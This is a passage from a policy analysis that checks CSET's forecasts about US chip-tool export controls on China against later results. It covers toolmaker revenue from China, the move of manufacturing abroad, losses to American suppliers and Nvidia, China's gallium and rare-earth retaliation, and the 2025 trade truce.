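In late 2022 the three large American toolmakers warned investors that the October rules could cost them up to $5.9 billion of revenue in 2023. At the 45 percent gross margin CSET assumed, that is up to $2.7 billion of gross profit, about three times CSET's two-year estimate for a 16 nm threshold. The figure is higher partly because the rules also covered memory fabs, many of which use older nodes.

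The actual loss was small and brief. Lam Research's sales to China fell from about $5.4 billion in its 2022 financial year to $4.5 billion in 2023, then rose to $6.3 billion in 2024. But the new orders came from Chinese fabs, whereas CSET had expected them to come from new fabs in other countries. The table compares the figures in CSET's brief with the companies' results for 2024.

| Toolmaker | China's share of revenue before the controls | China's share in financial year 2024 |
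|---|---|---|
| ASML | 15% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | 18% | 44% |
| Applied Materials | 29% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 16% | 42% |
| KLA | 16% | 43% |

The controls still allowed most tool sales to older fabs, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* concludes that they changed what China bought more than how much it bought. It attributes the surge in purchases mainly to stockpiling, since Chinese fabs expected new restrictions every year. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the tools they had bought and would probably buy fewer.

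ASML's sales to China have fallen only a little since then. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*) and forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion (金融界, 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*). Sales to China would therefore be about €9 billion, compared with €10.2 billion in 2024 and €2.9 billion in 2022, so stockpiling cannot explain the whole increase since 2022. China is also building many fabs for older chips, which ASML expects to support demand beyond 2027.

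China's share of ASML's sales has fallen mostly because of the AI boom. ASML's sales to the rest of the world will have roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. 金融界 reports that ASML's customers expect shortages until at least 2028 and that some are discussing orders for 2030. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for both EUV and immersion scanners by about 30 percent in 2027 but now thinks that is too little.

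When a toolmaker has more orders than it can fill, losing a Chinese customer costs it little, because another customer is waiting. Such high demand makes CSET's prediction look right without really testing it. A proper test would require a broad ban on sales to China during a period of ordinary demand, and there has been neither.

ASML opposes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen says the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet sees little threat from Chinese lithography firms at present, partly because they lack motivation, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a ban would give those firms the motivation. ASML would then lose sales to a Chinese competitor years later, a cost that CSET's two-year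 calculation leaves out.

### Moving production abroad

Toolmakers could also keep their Chinese customers by building their tools outside the United States. Barbe and Hunt examined this risk in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, published five months before the October 2022 rules. Applied Materials already did about half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory was in Malaysia. Between 2005 and 2020, the overseas share of floor space rose from 13 to 40 percent at Applied Materials and from zero to 67 percent at KLA.

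Barbe and Hunt did not think export controls had caused much of this. The four largest American toolmakers said publicly that they had foreign sites because of the supply of engineers, closeness to Asian customers, government support, good infrastructure and their purchases of foreign companies. None mentioned trade tensions, although such statements are self-serving. Trade data also showed that countries such as Singapore had about the same share of world tool exports in 2020 as in 2015. But the three biggest firms had told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their foreign factories if necessary.

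The shift sped up soon afterwards. CSIS found that the ratio of the three firms' tool sales in China to all US exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. If the three firms accounted for nearly all of those exports, about nine-tenths of their Chinese sales were shipped from the United States in 2016 and about a third in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that firms originally made much of this shift to avoid export controls legally. More recently, Chinese customers have demanded that suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

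This bears out Barbe and Hunt's warning, though some of the factories would have opened anyway. They opposed unilateral U.S. controls on tools because even rules that reach foreign factories encourage customers to find tools without American technology. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly argues that the unilateral controls greatly sped up Chinese efforts to stop using American tools.

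In *The True Impact*, Gregory Allen draws the opposite lesson. He argues that weak controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits, so Washington should strictly enforce its rules on foreign-made tools. The experience of YMTC, the Chinese memory maker, supports part of his case. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology from its production. A milder American policy after that might not have won back its trust. But YMTC feared controls because Washington had acted against other Chinese companies, which is the effect that Barbe and Hunt worried about.

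### The cost to American suppliers

The most careful estimate of what controls cost American companies comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

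In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which comes to roughly $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been and their employment 6.6 percent lower, but their capital spending did not fall measurably. They also dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list and did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries.

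The $130 billion is investors' estimate of future losses at the time of each listing, so later profits could be better or worse than they expected. The revenue and employment figures may be somewhat too high. Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing of a customer did not cause the supplier's largest fall in share price. Including these cases gave similar but less precise results.

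The lack of replacement customers seems to contradict CSET's prediction of a quick recovery. But the study covers listings of particular companies in many industries between 2010 and 2022, and the United States usually acted alone. Foreign firms that supplied the same Chinese customers gained revenue. CSET had warned about this, noting that leading American chip firms' revenue fell by a median of 4 to 9 percent after the United States listed Huawei. The study therefore supports CSET's advice to act jointly, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if all the toolmaking countries acted together.

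### Nvidia's losses

CSET warned that broad controls on finished chips could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry," and put China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 24 percent. But Nvidia's sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in its 2022 financial year to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, as it redesigned chips to comply with each new rule. China's share of its revenue still fell from 26 to 13 percent, because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster.

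In 2025, when Washington began to require licences for the H20, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. It had designed the chip for the Chinese market around earlier export rules, and customers elsewhere could buy better ones. Even after Washington relented, sales in China stayed low because Beijing discouraged purchases from Nvidia. Nvidia's total revenue still passed $200 billion in the year to January 2026.

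ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete loss of the Chinese market and argues that lower revenue would reduce the research spending on which American leadership depends. This argument is plausible for makers of ordinary chips, whose Chinese customers can more easily switch suppliers. It is less convincing for Nvidia, which can sell nearly every advanced chip TSMC makes for it. The loss of Chinese customers would matter much more if demand for AI chips fell below supply.

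### The retaliation CSET expected

CSET considered whether China might respond by restricting raw materials, trying harder to replace foreign technology, or penalising foreign companies. It thought drastic penalties unlikely because they would drive supply chains out of China.

Among raw materials, CSET was most concerned about rare earths and gallium. China processed nearly all the world's rare earths, including those mined in the United States. But CSET noted that China's brief restrictions in 2010 had backfired. Japan invested in an Australian producer, Lynas, and China's share of mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018.

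CSET rated the risk from gallium "only moderate" for four reasons:

- Manufacturers make the vast majority of chips on silicon wafers, and use gallium compounds mainly for special purposes such as defence and space.
- China supplied only half of American gallium imports.
- Producers could in principle extract 2,775 tonnes a year, compared with actual output of 720 tonnes in 2019.
- American tariffs were already encouraging buyers to look outside China.

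The second reason was doubtful from the start. CSET conceded in a footnote that some of the other imports might be Chinese gallium that foreign firms had refined.

### What China did

China began to restrict minerals in 2023. Beijing officially justified its mineral controls on grounds of national security, but the dates suggest retaliation.

| Date | Earlier step by the United States or an ally | China's measure |
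|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The October 2022 rules | Told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron |
| July 2023 | Dutch limits on immersion scanners, three days earlier | Required licences for gallium and germanium exports from August |
| December 2024 | US controls on memory and tools, one day earlier | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
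| April 2025 | New US tariffs, two days earlier | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| September 2025 | New Entity List additions, one day earlier | Opened an anti-dumping investigation of American analog chips |
| October 2025 | BIS's rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones, ten days earlier | Announced much wider rare-earth controls that also covered foreign-made goods |

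CSET was roughly right about gallium. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, less than Nvidia's write-off on the H20. A ban could still seriously harm particular defence suppliers.

It underestimated the danger from rare earths, partly because it looked at their use in making chips, when China could also retaliate by restricting materials that other industries need. China's April 2025 controls did their damage through magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need in large numbers. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it could not get enough of them.

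The October 2025 rules would have gone further. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export many goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China would have judged applications case by case when the materials were for making chips at 14 nm and below. The rules closely resembled American controls on foreign-made products, but with China as the supplier other countries could not avoid.

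### Rare earths in the trade talks

The United States first responded with a chokepoint of its own, telling the leading suppliers of EDA software in late May 2025 that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. CSET had proposed controls on this software to hold back Chinese fabs and chip designers, but Washington used them as a bargaining tool.

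Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to allow H20 sales to the agreement on magnets. The Financial Times reported that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough new measures against China while the talks continued.

Trump and Xi agreed on a wider truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October rare-earth rules for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the April licensing system but promised to approve exports more readily. In return, BIS suspended its rule extending export restrictions to companies owned by listed ones.

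China's pressure over rare earths worked mainly against new US restrictions and attempts to close gaps in old ones. The 2022 controls on advanced fabs and the ban on Blackwell chips stayed in place. The one-year suspension of China's October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026, nine days before BIS's rule on rented chips took effect. If China answered that rule with new limits on minerals, that would be evidence that the truce depended on Washington adding no major controls.

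### Whether CSET should have given retaliation more weight

An appendix to the CSET brief listed materials for which the United States depended on China, which supplied 80 percent of its rare-earth imports, 60 percent of its antimony and 59 percent of its germanium. The brief recommended government support for American refineries. It also advised Washington to keep controls on finished chips narrow and to avoid tariffs meant only to gain an economic advantage, so that China would have less reason to retaliate. The United States did neither, and China imposed its April 2025 rare-earth controls immediately after American tariffs. China might have held back if Washington had followed the advice, but nobody can show that it would have.

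CSET's plan gave too little weight to retaliation. When CSET compared thresholds from 45 nm to 5 nm, it considered lost sales and the effect on Chinese fabs, but not the risk of Chinese countermeasures. It also treated the 2010 episode as too reassuring, since its own figures showed that other countries had opened mines but still depended on China for processing.

The other important difference was how quickly each country's controls did damage. Carmakers have to keep buying magnets, just as fabs have to keep buying photoresist, so a shortage can close a car plant within weeks. American controls on tools reduce what China can make several years later. In a negotiation, the government facing immediate factory closures has more reason to give way, even if the other country would suffer more in the long run.

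The United States could have reduced this weakness before it tightened its controls. It imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting those inside magnets and finished goods. CSET proposed spending $920 million to compensate toolmakers for a 16 nm threshold. A stockpile of magnets and the scarcer rare earths would probably have cost less than that and given American manufacturers time to find other suppliers. Replacing Chinese processing would take much longer, as the United States had learned since 2010.
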